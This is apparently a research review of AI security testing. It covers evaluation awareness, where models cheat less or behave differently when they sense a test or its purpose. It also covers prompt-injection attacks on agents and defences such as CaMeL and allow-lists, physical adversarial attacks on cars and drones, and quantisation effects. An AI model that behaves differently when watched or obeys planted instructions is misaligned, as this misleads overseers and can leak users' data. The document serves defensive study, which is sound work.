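A model's interpretation of a test's purpose may affect its results more than its suspicion that it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose substantially improved its results, and telling it a false purpose made them substantially worse.

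Results for Claude Fable 5.2 suggest that this may vary between models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment, which its author calls very tentative, that gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The line gave the models a clue about the test's purpose as well as its existence, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's.

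In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed signs that the model's awareness of being tested had influenced a specific choice. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the system card gives little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. A tester therefore can't correct a safety score for this awareness by adding or subtracting a few points.

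Although these studies examined models' own behavior rather than their resistance to outside attackers, an injection test can contain similar clues. When ChatGPT refused the account-recovery page in Rahman and Kim's test, it said that the page contained only a placeholder. It may have refused partly because the material looked fake, a clue that a real attacker would have no reason to leave.

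## Which system architectures protect an enterprise agent best?

Rahman and Kim couldn't tell what had protected ChatGPT in their test because they could neither see nor change its wrapper. A company that builds its own agent can keep the same model, change one part of the wrapper at a time and attack each version. This makes system architecture much easier to test than network architecture.

### Four ways to stop a planted instruction

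*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. An attacker has sent the user a calendar invitation with a hidden instruction to email the schedule to an outside address too.

One defence is to train the model to ignore instructions planted in the documents it reads. The developer shows it many documents that contain such instructions and rewards it for carrying on with the user's task. The agent's software then marks which text came from the user and which came from outside. The model still has to recognise, in each new document, when a sentence is an order from someone with no authority to give it. Training makes this more likely but does not guarantee it.

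Filters work without changing the model, but they don't guarantee protection either. A filter on the invitation has to detect an attack from its wording, and a filter on the outgoing email has to detect private information even if the model has disguised it.

A planner/reader split uses two models. The planner receives only the user's request and writes the steps: read the calendar, format the result and email it to John Doe. The reader formats the calendar text but has no tools, and the planner never receives that text. The invitation therefore can't add a recipient, however it is worded. This defence doesn't depend on detecting the attack, but the software must distinguish trusted text from untrusted text. The attacker can still change what the email to John Doe says.

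The last approach limits where data may go. Ordinary code checks each outgoing address against an allow-list of permitted destinations. Even if the attacker completely fools the model, the schedule can't reach any other address through that tool. The user also can't send it to a new client until someone adds the client's address to the list.

### One model with different defences

Rahman and Kim compared these approaches on an agent running Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. They reused the task from their GPT-4o test, in which pages presented leaking a fake secret as a routine technical step.

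| Defence | Secret leaked |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Channel separation (outside text in its own input channel) | 38.8% |
| SecAlign, a published fine-tuning defence | 32.5% |
| Planner/reader split | 0% |
| Destination allow-list | 0% |

With the split, the agent still wrote an adequate summary in nine of ten runs on clean pages, a utility of 90%.

SecAlign did work against the kind of attack it was designed for. When a page contained a crude instruction to print a phrase, the undefended model followed it in all 20 trials and the SecAlign model followed it in none. But this training evidently didn't carry over to protecting a secret in an agent with tools.

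The three nonzero results don't support a ranking, since each seems to come from about 80 trials of only eight wordings. The two zeros are more dependable, but they are partly true by definition. A leak meant sending the secret to an untrusted address, which the allow-list blocks, and the split kept the secret away from the model that read the page. The agent made only one decision per run and never had a legitimate reason to send the secret anywhere, so the experiment can't show how often a real company could list its destinations in advance.

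Rahman and Kim also tried output filters on GPT-4o. A filter that searched for the secret's exact text barely helped once the attacker asked for the secret in coded form. An improved filter decoded the formats they had anticipated, but the secret got past it every time in one format they hadn't.

### When attackers adapt to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against relying on training and filters. It tests 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Three added protective wording to the prompt, three trained the model, four used filters, and two relied on a check supposedly hidden from the attacker. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

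For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose an automated attack they expected to work and gave it a large computing budget. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. The automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. The most resistant filter, PIGuard, still let 71% through. People and an automated search both attacked a subset of the scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of these, and the people collectively succeeded in all of them.

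These rates can't be used to rank the 12 defences, because Nasr and colleagues largely kept the benchmark from each original paper. Their attacks on filters also used the filter's confidence score, which an outsider would rarely see. None of the 12 defences split a planner from a reader or restricted destinations, so the study doesn't test those approaches. Five of the study's researchers had helped create CaMeL, the best-known system that does both.

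*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences, including CaMeL, on five models. Its attacker was much weaker. It used a language model to revise each planted instruction six times, and learned only how often the earlier versions had worked. The tasks came mainly from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated banking, messaging and travel bookings.

With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but 28.0% of the adapted ones succeeded, compared with 52.4% with no defence. Against Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls to a policy based on the user's request, 7.7% succeeded. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced completion of ordinary tasks the most. PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, also cut task completion by a quarter to a half on every model because they removed harmless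 text that the agent needed.

Better training may narrow the gap. *SecPO* (2026) describes training a model on injections optimised to beat it. This reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks about tenfold compared with Meta SecAlign, with almost no change in utility. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest waiting until skilled people have attacked the method before relying on it.

### How CaMeL works

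CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, enforces the planner/reader split in software. The planner writes a short program using only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. A conventional software interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and passes any outside text to the reader. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against security policies, such as a rule against emailing a private file to someone without access to it.

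If $u$ is the user's request, $d$ is the outside material and $P(u)$ is the program, the split guarantees that

$$\text{actions}(u,d)\subseteq\text{actions written in }P(u)\quad\text{for every }d$$

An attacker who controls $d$ can't add an action to the program but can still influence the details of the actions already in it. For example, if the user asks the agent to email a report to the address in a document, the attacker can change the address without changing the program, and only a policy can prevent this.

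Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured the effect of the policies by running CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. With the policies off, CaMeL completed 67% of tasks with one model and 71% with the other, and 5 of 622 attacks succeeded. With the policies on, all 588 attacks failed, but CaMeL completed only 37.5% of tasks with either model. There were only 16 different tasks, so the completion rates are uncertain. TypeGuard, a similar system, had a similar drop on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, completing 15 of 21 with its policies off and 8 with them on.

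The policies halved the agent's usefulness and stopped only five attacks, but the attacks were fixed in advance. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the user's task didn't call for the actions the attacker needed, so the split alone was normally enough. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would concentrate on the other 47, where the policies matter more.

Garby and colleagues' own system, Randori, lets the planner approve certain uses of outside data before an attacker could have influenced the planner. Randori completed 65% to 75% of the tasks, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both cases, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's guarantee also excludes this kind of attack. A system can't tell a forged bill from a real one by tracking where data came from when the user has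 told the agent to make whatever payment the bill describes.

The software can also fail to implement the design correctly. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL could start treating untrusted text as trusted after inserting it into a longer text.

### Protecting several agents, or narrower ones

Many enterprise systems divide work among several agents, and protecting each one separately may not protect the whole system. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. All three used CaMeL with its security policies turned off. The coordinating agent included a summary of the database in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. An instruction planted in the database therefore made the messaging agent email the applicants'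 details to an outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data separately between agents. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0% with the fix. These averages depend heavily on the older models in the test. Without protection, the rate was 36.1% for GPT-4.1 but already zero for GPT-5.5, so the test's static attacks couldn't show whether CaMeL made GPT-5.5 safer.

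CaMeL also made the agents less useful. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent separately lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The fix lowered it by about another three points on average. Stronger models may be better at writing a plan before seeing the data, in which case isolation should reduce completion rates less as models improve.

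A company may not need a design as elaborate as CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs based on the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger a harmful action after an agent reads it. In the simplest, the model chooses from a fixed menu of actions and never sees the results. A customer-service bot could use this design to find a customer's last order or open the password settings.

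Another design suits a company that wants to find this month's invoices and email the details to its accountants. A separate model checks whether each file is one of those invoices and can answer only yes or no. An attacker can get a malicious file wrongly counted as an invoice, but that file can't affect how the system handles the others. A third design protects against the user. It turns a customer's request into a database search and then deletes the original wording, so the customer can't use it to manipulate the bot into offering a discount.

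Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten applications of these designs but don't measure attack success or utility. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with the current kind of language model. Their designs improve safety by limiting what each agent can do.

### Protection, usefulness and speed

A guardrail can look effective just by blocking almost everything. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, tested six guardrails on simulated household robots, with GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.2 planning the robots' actions. They used five kinds of jailbreak on 300 dangerous instructions, such as starting a fire, and also gave the robots 300 safe tasks. The table shows results for GPT-4o with four of the guardrails, all using text only. An intervention means the guardrail stepped in at least once, even if the harm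 still happened.

| Guardrail | Attacks causing harm | Intervened in attacks | Safe tasks blocked | Safe tasks completed | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | – | – | 64.8% | 1.00× |
| AgentSpec (fixed rules) | 35.6% | 19.5% | 3.4% | 63.8% | 1.03× |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision (classifier, checking plans) | 21.2% | 55.6% | 21.7% | 53.0% | about 1× |
| EMBGuard (classifier, checking plans) | 19.6% | 62.0% | 31.1% | 45.8% | about 1× |
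| RoboSafe (language model checks each action) | 5.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% | 4.45× |

RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but it intervened almost as often in safe tasks as in attacks. Llama Guard distinguished between the two much better when it checked the user's instruction instead of the robot's plan. In that setup, it intervened in 60% of attacks and blocked only 2.7% of safe tasks, although 20.1% of attacks still caused harm.

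The 12 configurations of these guardrails ranked in the same order with both planning models. Llama Guard came first when used to check instructions, and RoboSafe came last. The ranking used an average that gave equal weight to two measures of protection, two of usefulness and one of speed. A buyer who cared mainly about preventing harm would give protection more weight. The automated attacks targeted the planning model rather than the guardrails, so an attacker who adapted to a guardrail would probably succeed more often.

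### Where isolation stops working

Isolation works best when the planner can predict the steps. This is often impossible in computer use, because each click depends on what appears on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026), the planner wrote a long program in advance, with branches for what might appear. These programs contained about 41 tool calls each, compared with five for AgentDojo tasks.

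The isolated agent reportedly kept up to 57% of the performance of a leading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. This figure appears to cover only the 109 tasks that the unprotected agent had completed, and it includes every task where at least one of five plans worked. On the first try, the isolated agent completed 28% of those tasks. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

Attackers can also exploit the branches, in what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, an advert can imitate a cookie notice so that the agent clicks on it while following a legitimate step for closing such notices. The attacker chooses when and where the agent uses an existing action. Foerster and colleagues tried two ways of cross-checking what was on the screen, and attacks got past both.

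Office requests can be just as open-ended. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when the user let outside material determine the agent's actions, as in "do everything on my to-do list". With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, adapted attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time on such requests and 17.3% of the time when the user specified everything. With Progent, the success rate was at most 11% on both kinds of request. But Progent was safe partly because, for many open-ended requests, it allowed only tools that read information, which kept the agent from doing what the user had asked.

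*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports results that seem to contradict the case for system-level controls. It tested agents that work by typing commands into a computer, so their one tool can do almost anything. Adapted versions of Progent and CaMeL didn't measurably reduce attack success on any of five models, and Progent cut GPT-4o-mini's task completion from 54% to 17%. Meta SecAlign's training did reduce attack success, from 25.8% to 11.5% on an 8-billion-parameter model and from 29.6% to 7.8% on a 70-billion-parameter one.

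The contradiction is smaller than it looks. The adapted CaMeL checked commands but didn't separate the planner from the reader, so the same model read untrusted text and decided what to do. The judge also counted an agent as compromised if it adopted the attacker's goal in its reasoning, so it may have counted attacks as successful even when the controls blocked their commands. And the attacks weren't designed to beat Meta SecAlign, which failed badly against attacks that Nasr and colleagues designed to beat it. Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own adaptations.

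For an enterprise agent with a predictable job, a planner/reader split combined with limits on where the agent can send data has the best support. Adding training and filters can stop some attacks that isolation leaves open. But the split and the limits protect only what someone has configured them to protect. If an allow-list includes a public file-sharing site, for instance, an attacker with an account there could receive stolen files at an approved address. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks and defences for agents, also notes that CaMeL assumes a trustworthy request and correct policies, and that several individually permitted transfers may still combine into a leak.

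Asking a person to approve doubtful actions can make strict permissions more workable, but the permissions can still reduce the agent's utility. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), a permission system for Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered utility by 8.6 percentage points even with simulated human approval. Real approvers may also be less careful than simulated ones. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions.

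## Do attacks that fool a laboratory vision model also fool the embedded product?

An enterprise agent's permissions can stop a harmful action even after an attacker has fooled the model. The control software in a car or drone can do the same, even if its designers weren't thinking about attackers. But it can also turn a small error into a crash, and tests on real products have found examples of both.

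### Three attacks on four cars

Researchers have published many stickers and posters that fool traffic-sign detectors, but they have rarely tried them on cars that people can buy. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three such attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. All three aim to stop the car from detecting a sign. The cars' software is closed, so the researchers used transfer attacks, developing each one on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and printing the resulting patterns.

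Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limit signs. One car, C2, could read both. The researchers tested these five functions with three attacks on each of two substitute detectors, which gave 30 combinations. For each combination, they drove past the sign three times on the roof of a parking structure. An attack succeeded if the car didn't display the sign when the driver needed it.

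The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. In the papers that introduced the attacks, the success rate for transfer between laboratory models averaged 51.6%.

Both successes behind the 6.67% were against C2's stop-sign function, which two of the six printed patterns defeated in every run, so the figure doesn't describe any of the cars. The laboratory rates also didn't predict which attack would do best. One of the two successful patterns came from RP2, whose original paper had reported a transfer rate of only 18.9%. FTE had the highest reported rate, 89.8%, and its inventors had fooled a commercial vehicle with it, but it failed against all four cars.

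Three runs per combination is very few, because an attack that works half the time will still fail all three runs one time in eight. Some of the 28 combinations may therefore work occasionally. But none worked in any of the 84 runs, so they are very unlikely to typically work half the time. The two averages also count different things, since earlier papers generally averaged over video frames and the car test counted whole drives past a sign.

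### What happens when a car remembers a sign

Wang and colleagues think a major reason for the low success rate is that many cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute, and drove the car past the spot where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still responded to the missing sign in every run. Ordinary object tracking usually keeps a detection for less than three seconds.

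To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign and store it. To fake a sign, it has to work only once. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ at each of $m$ independent moments, then

$$\Pr(\text{hide})=p^m\qquad\Pr(\text{fake})=1-(1-p)^m$$

The table shows the results for ten moments.

| Success at each moment | Hiding a sign | Faking a sign |
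|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 10% | almost 0% | 65% |

However, the moments in a real approach aren't independent. If a sticker works either throughout an approach or not at all, and works on 90% of approaches, hiding and faking both succeed 90% of the time. Success rates for real attacks will usually fall between this 90% and the table's figures.

Speed also matters because a slower car has more chances to detect the sign. Suppose a car can see a sign from 30 metres away and needs one second to store it. It has about 2.7 chances at 25 mph and 13.4 at 5 mph. If the attack succeeds 90% of the time at each chance, it hides the sign for the whole approach 75% of the time at 25 mph and 24% at 5 mph. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph for safety, so their test may have understated how well these attacks would hide a sign from a car in normal traffic.

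Memory can't fully explain these results. The car labelled C1 no longer retained the stop sign after 20 seconds, the shortest wait tested, yet all six patterns failed against it. C2 retained the sign for the full minute and was the only car the attacks fooled. C1 may have a memory shorter than 20 seconds, which this test couldn't detect, or its camera or network may have been less vulnerable to these patterns.

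### Earlier claims, recalculated

An attack's success usually varies with distance, so Wang and colleagues' full formulas divide the distance $d$ from which a car can detect the sign into $n$ segments. If $f_i$ is the success rate in segment $i$, $v$ is the car's speed and $t$ is the time it needs to store a sign, then

$$\Pr(\text{hide})=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}\qquad\Pr(\text{fake})=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)^{d/(nvt)}$$

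The exponent is the number of moments in each segment. An ordinary average over distances can be very misleading here. An attack that always fails in the far half of the approach and always works in the near half has an average success rate of 50%, but against a car with this kind of memory, it will never hide a sign and will always fake one.

The researchers printed the three hiding attacks, tested them outdoors on the detectors they were designed for, and calculated how memory would affect the results.

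| Attack | Average over distances | Worst distance | Calculated with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0%, at 5–10 m | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6%, at 5–10 m | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1%, at 15–20 m | 5.2% |

RP2 worked on every frame beyond 25 metres, but a car would have stored the sign as it got closer.

The formulas also reverse the ranking of the two versions of SIB. Judged by averages, the version that hides signs was about three times as successful as the version that fakes them. With memory included, faking succeeds 87.6% of the time and hiding 45.1%. A published improvement to faking attacks also matters little when memory is included. It raised RP2's average success rate from under 70% to over 80%, but only from 98.2% to 100% with memory.

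These are calculations for laboratory detectors, not road tests, and they assume speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to a second. When the attacks were transferred to six other detectors, accounting for memory reduced the average success rate of hiding from 39.1% to 12.6%, much closer to the 6.67% in the cars. Memory is therefore a plausible major cause of the difference, though the problem of C1 remains.

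### Faked signs in production cars

If memory helps attackers who fake signs, such attacks should succeed often on real cars. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested posters that detectors recognize as signs but most people don't (*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*). They drove two production cars of different brands past the posters ten times in each scenario, clearing the cars' memory between runs. In 97% of runs, the car falsely displayed a speed limit of 5 km/h or a warning about children crossing.

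This fits the prediction but is weak evidence that memory was responsible. In outdoor tests on a laboratory detector, the speed limit poster worked on 97% to 99% of frames, so it would probably have fooled a car with no memory. Memory would matter more for the researchers' fake stop sign, which worked on only 47.8% of frames at night. They argue that memory could raise the success rate to 100% for the whole system, while the formula gives 96% for five independent moments.

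Making a sign appear on the dashboard is also easier than making a car brake. In a driving simulation by Ma and colleagues, their fake stop sign stopped the car in all ten runs, while SIB's never did. The car detected SIB's sign only at close range, too late to affect its driving. A single detection may be enough, but it has to happen while the control software still has time to act.

### Drones that follow an umbrella

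Some consumer drones can follow a person and film them. The drone's tracker draws a box around the person in each picture, and the control software keeps the box the same size by flying the drone forward if the box shrinks and backward if it grows. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked this system with an umbrella printed with a pattern that makes the tracker draw its box around a small part of the umbrella instead of the whole person. The software then flies the drone closer, as if the person had moved away.

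The attack fooled all three purchased drones, each of which was flown ten times. The DJI Mini 4 Pro, which began 12 metres away, came within nine metres in six flights, close enough for a net gun to capture it, and within six metres in three. It never crashed. The DJI Neo crashed in six flights and the HoverAir X1 in eight.

Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones lack a check on the tracker's state that the Mini 4 Pro has. They may be right, but the lighter drones also follow people from only about two metres away, so they had much less distance to cover before crashing. The crash rates therefore don't show which drone has the most robust tracker.

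The results differ from those of the car study, where attackers fooled one car out of four, partly because the software uses the network's output differently. A car that remembers signs needs only one correct detection to defeat a hiding attack. Each wrong box moves a drone, which then takes its next picture from the new position, so errors can build up.

Only one of the umbrella patterns worked on the drones, so Xie and colleagues' success rate would have been far below 100% if they had counted combinations of pattern and product, as Wang and colleagues did. In the laboratory, the successful pattern had an average score of only 18.2% when transferred to other trackers. Like RP2's 18.9%, this was a poor guide to how the attack would perform on a real product.

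### Robot and vehicle tests from 2026

More recent physical tests have mostly used research systems. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) describes a printed patch that cut a robot arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. The arm is a commercial product, but the model controlling it, OpenVLA-7B, is an open research model. *Beyond Crash* (2026) uses a small car on indoor tracks to test an attack that steers a self-driving vehicle to a destination the attacker chooses.

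Printed words can also fool a robot whose model reads text. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) describes such attacks on models for driving, emergency drone landings and aerial searches. The highest success rate was 95.5%, against the drone tracking system CloudTrack, according to The Decoder. In one case, a sign with the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" made the system mistake a civilian vehicle for a police car. These attacks are similar to indirect prompt injection, except that the text is on a physical sign instead of in an email.

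None of these tests attacked a production car, although outsiders can run controlled tests on one. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports that Tesla's Full Self-Driving passed all ten cases in a track test with a dummy vehicle turning left and a dummy child crossing the road. Nobody tried to deceive the car, so the result is weak evidence about its adversarial robustness.

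### What changes between the laboratory and the device

A laboratory test usually gives the network an image file. In a product, the image first passes through a lens, a sensor and software that adjusts brightness and size, any of which may remove an attack that changes the image by only a few brightness steps. Larger printed patterns survive better, but they still depend on light and distance. The fake stop sign, for example, worked poorly at night.

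Other sensors or a map may then contradict the camera if the product combines their data, which is called sensor fusion. Wang and colleagues ruled out maps as the reason their attacks failed, because no map contained the temporary signs on the roof. They found no evidence in manuals or on official websites that the tested brands use other sensors to read signs, but they couldn't inspect the software.

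The network itself also changes when developers prepare it to run on a small chip. They usually quantise it, storing its numbers at lower precision, typically as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. A compiler then translates the network into instructions for that chip, and may combine operations or round at different points. The network in the product can therefore behave differently from the one its developers tested. The effects of the compiler and the lower precision are hard to separate, and none of the studies here separates them.

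Quantisation can weaken a network even without an attack. *Recti-Q* (2026) found that reducing weights to 4 bits barely changed accuracy on standard pictures but made networks worse at handling unusual ones. One small transformer lost about four percentage points of accuracy on sketches, which a developer testing only on standard pictures would have missed.

### How rounding can hide a weakness

Rounding turns a smooth slope into a staircase. If $s$ is the height of each step, a value $z$ becomes

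$$Q(z)=s\cdot\mathrm{round}(z/s)$$

On the flat part of a step, a tiny change to $z$ does not affect $Q(z)$, so the gradient is zero. At the edge of a step, the gradient is undefined. An attack that follows the gradient therefore gets no useful direction, which is another form of gradient masking.

*Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks on 8-bit and 32-bit versions of a small network trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack removed. The first three rows come from Costa and Pinto's 2024 study of the same kind of network.

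| Attack | 8-bit network | 32-bit network |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO (estimates the gradient from confidence scores) | 0.0 | 63.6 |
| Square Attack, $\ell_\infty$ (tries random changes) | 5.2 | 82.2 |
| Boundary Attack (uses only the final label) | 81.0 | 80.6 |
| Projected gradient descent, transferred from a substitute | 47.3 | 44.6 |

The last two rows show that the 8-bit network is vulnerable, although the first two make it look almost immune. Square Attack doesn't use the gradient, but it does need confidence scores to tell whether a random change has helped. If rounding leaves a score unchanged, the attack gets little information from it.

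Rounding may still give some real protection against very small changes. The Boundary Attack altered pixels by up to 8% of the brightness range on the 8-bit network but only 1% on the 32-bit one. The transferred attack is a fairer comparison because it had the same limit on pixel changes for both networks, and it was about equally effective against both.

Huckelberry and colleagues conclude that their attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantised hardware. Their figures don't really support this, since the attack worked nearly as well without quantisation. They show that the 8-bit network had much the same weakness as the unquantised one, but that some attacks couldn't find it. The researchers also fed pictures directly into the chip, bypassing the camera, so their results don't show how well a printed version of the attack would work. On a second task, detecting whether a picture contains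 a person, the transferred attacks lowered the accuracy of both the quantised and unquantised networks by only 10 to 13 points.

Rounding a network's values to fewer bits can make it seem more robust than it is. In *Defensive Quantization* (2019), one 2-bit network classified 71.0% of images correctly under white-box attack but only 61.6% under black-box attack. An attacker who knows more about the network should not do worse, so the white-box attack must have missed some inputs that fool it. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) traced the effect to rounding the values that pass between layers, since rounding only the weights gave no apparent protection. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020) found the same false robustness in networks whose values are rounded to two levels, and *Securing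 LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns of it in language models on small devices.

### What controlled studies of quantisation find

Studies have disagreed about whether quantisation makes networks more or less robust. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2024) attributes the conflict to differences in how researchers prepared the networks, especially whether and when they used adversarial training. The paper varies these choices on one small convolutional network. The table gives the network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attack could change each colour value by up to eight steps out of 255.

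| Preparation | 4-bit | 8-bit | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, then rounding | 0.02% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, then rounding | 47.8% | 46.6% | 46.4% |
| Adversarial training, then retraining on clean pictures | 0.1% | 0.03% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, then more adversarial training | 48.5% | 47.4% | 46.3% |

Precision hardly matters in any row, but training makes a very large difference. Developers often retrain a network while quantising it to recover lost accuracy. Here, retraining on clean pictures raised the 8-bit network's ordinary accuracy from 77% to 90% but destroyed its robustness. A supplier that tested the network before this step would have a good robustness score that didn't apply to the network it shipped.

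Lower precision did help against much weaker attacks. With a limit of one step, rounding the values between layers to 2 bits raised robust accuracy by 33 points, though gradient masking may account for part of that gain.

Stickers and posters are closer to patch attacks, which drastically change one area of a picture. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2025) tested whether patches made on 32-bit networks also fool quantised ones. On CIFAR-10, patches made on one convolutional network fooled a different one 84% of the time at 32 bits and 75% at 2 bits. On ImageNet, the success rate of one set of patches fell from 99% to 56%.

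Guesmi and colleagues conclude that low precision doesn't significantly weaken patch attacks. Their CIFAR-10 results support this better than their ImageNet results, where the success rate fell by nearly half. Even the lower rate would be alarming in a product. The researchers designed these patches for the 32-bit network, so an attacker who designed patches for the quantised network could do better.

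### Why these tests can't rank network types

Wang and colleagues agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which car was which. They say the four cars they tested are on a list of five models that includes the Tesla Model 3 and Toyota Camry. Ma and colleagues also withheld their cars' brands, so readers can't tell whether the posters fooled a car that had resisted the stickers.

Naming the products wouldn't be enough to compare their architectures. Xie and colleagues named all three drones, but the manufacturers' tracking software is closed, so it isn't known whether the networks inside are convolutional, transformers or a mixture. The successful umbrella pattern came from an attack on a transformer-based tracker, and Xie and colleagues suggest that such attacks transfer better than those made on convolutional networks. This doesn't tell us which kind of network resists attacks better.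 The pattern also happened to look like a standing person, which might explain its success just as well.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in US cars in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four brands. Models from the same brand may use different cameras, networks or suppliers.

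Even when researchers know the network, its robustness ranking can depend on the test. Ma and colleagues tried their fake stop sign on DETR, a transformer-based detector, and on several convolutional ones. In a digital simulation with varied sizes and angles, the sign fooled DETR 42% of the time, the lowest rate among eight detectors. When they printed the sign and filmed it from straight ahead on a sunny day, it fooled DETR in 99% of frames, a higher rate than for any of the four YOLO detectors.

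## How can a comparison across products be made fair?

Most of the problems that distort comparisons between products have a remedy, and the remedies fit together into one procedure:

1. State whether the claim is about the network architecture, the model, the wrapper or the whole product.
2. Fix the threat model, including which harms count and how serious they are.
3. Give attackers the same resources against every product.
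4. Adapt the attacks to each product.
5. Check the judge's errors separately on each product.
6. Record versions, dates and settings.
7. Measure how well each product does legitimate work under the same settings.
8. Publish the uncertainty along with the result.

The order matters because the claim determines what has to stay the same, and collecting more data cannot correct a test of the wrong threat model.

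### What existing guidance covers

Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations in their position paper. Testers should define exactly what they are measuring, and compare only quantities that would support the claim if their true values were known. They should also check that complying with each test request would be harmful, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method. These recommendations cover the claim, the threat model and the judge, but they leave out utility and say little about sample size, because the paper is mainly about systematic error rather than chance. Nguyen and colleagues add that testers should match the number of responses and report how failures accumulate over repeated tries.

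Official guidance has mostly concerned other kinds of test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide to automated benchmarks in January 2026, with guidelines on further types of evaluation planned. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from a network of nine countries and the European Union, explicitly excludes red teaming and tests of agents. Under one of its principles, testers should always score answers in the same way but may need different prompts for different models to find out what each can do. The same reasoning supports adapting attacks to each product.

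### What has to stay the same

| Claim about | What differs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Network architecture | The network's design | Training, size, wrapper, attacker's resources |
| Model | The whole trained model | Wrapper, attacker's resources |
| Wrapper | Filters, permissions and the rest of the wrapper | Model, attacker's resources |
| Whole product | Everything the vendor supplies | Attacker's goals and resources |

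A crossed design, which tests each model in each wrapper, can support claims about both the models and the wrappers. Suppose one vendor sells model A in wrapper X and another sells model B in wrapper Y. The attack success rates (ASRs) below are invented.

| | Wrapper X | Wrapper Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 20% |
| Model B | 1% | 8% |

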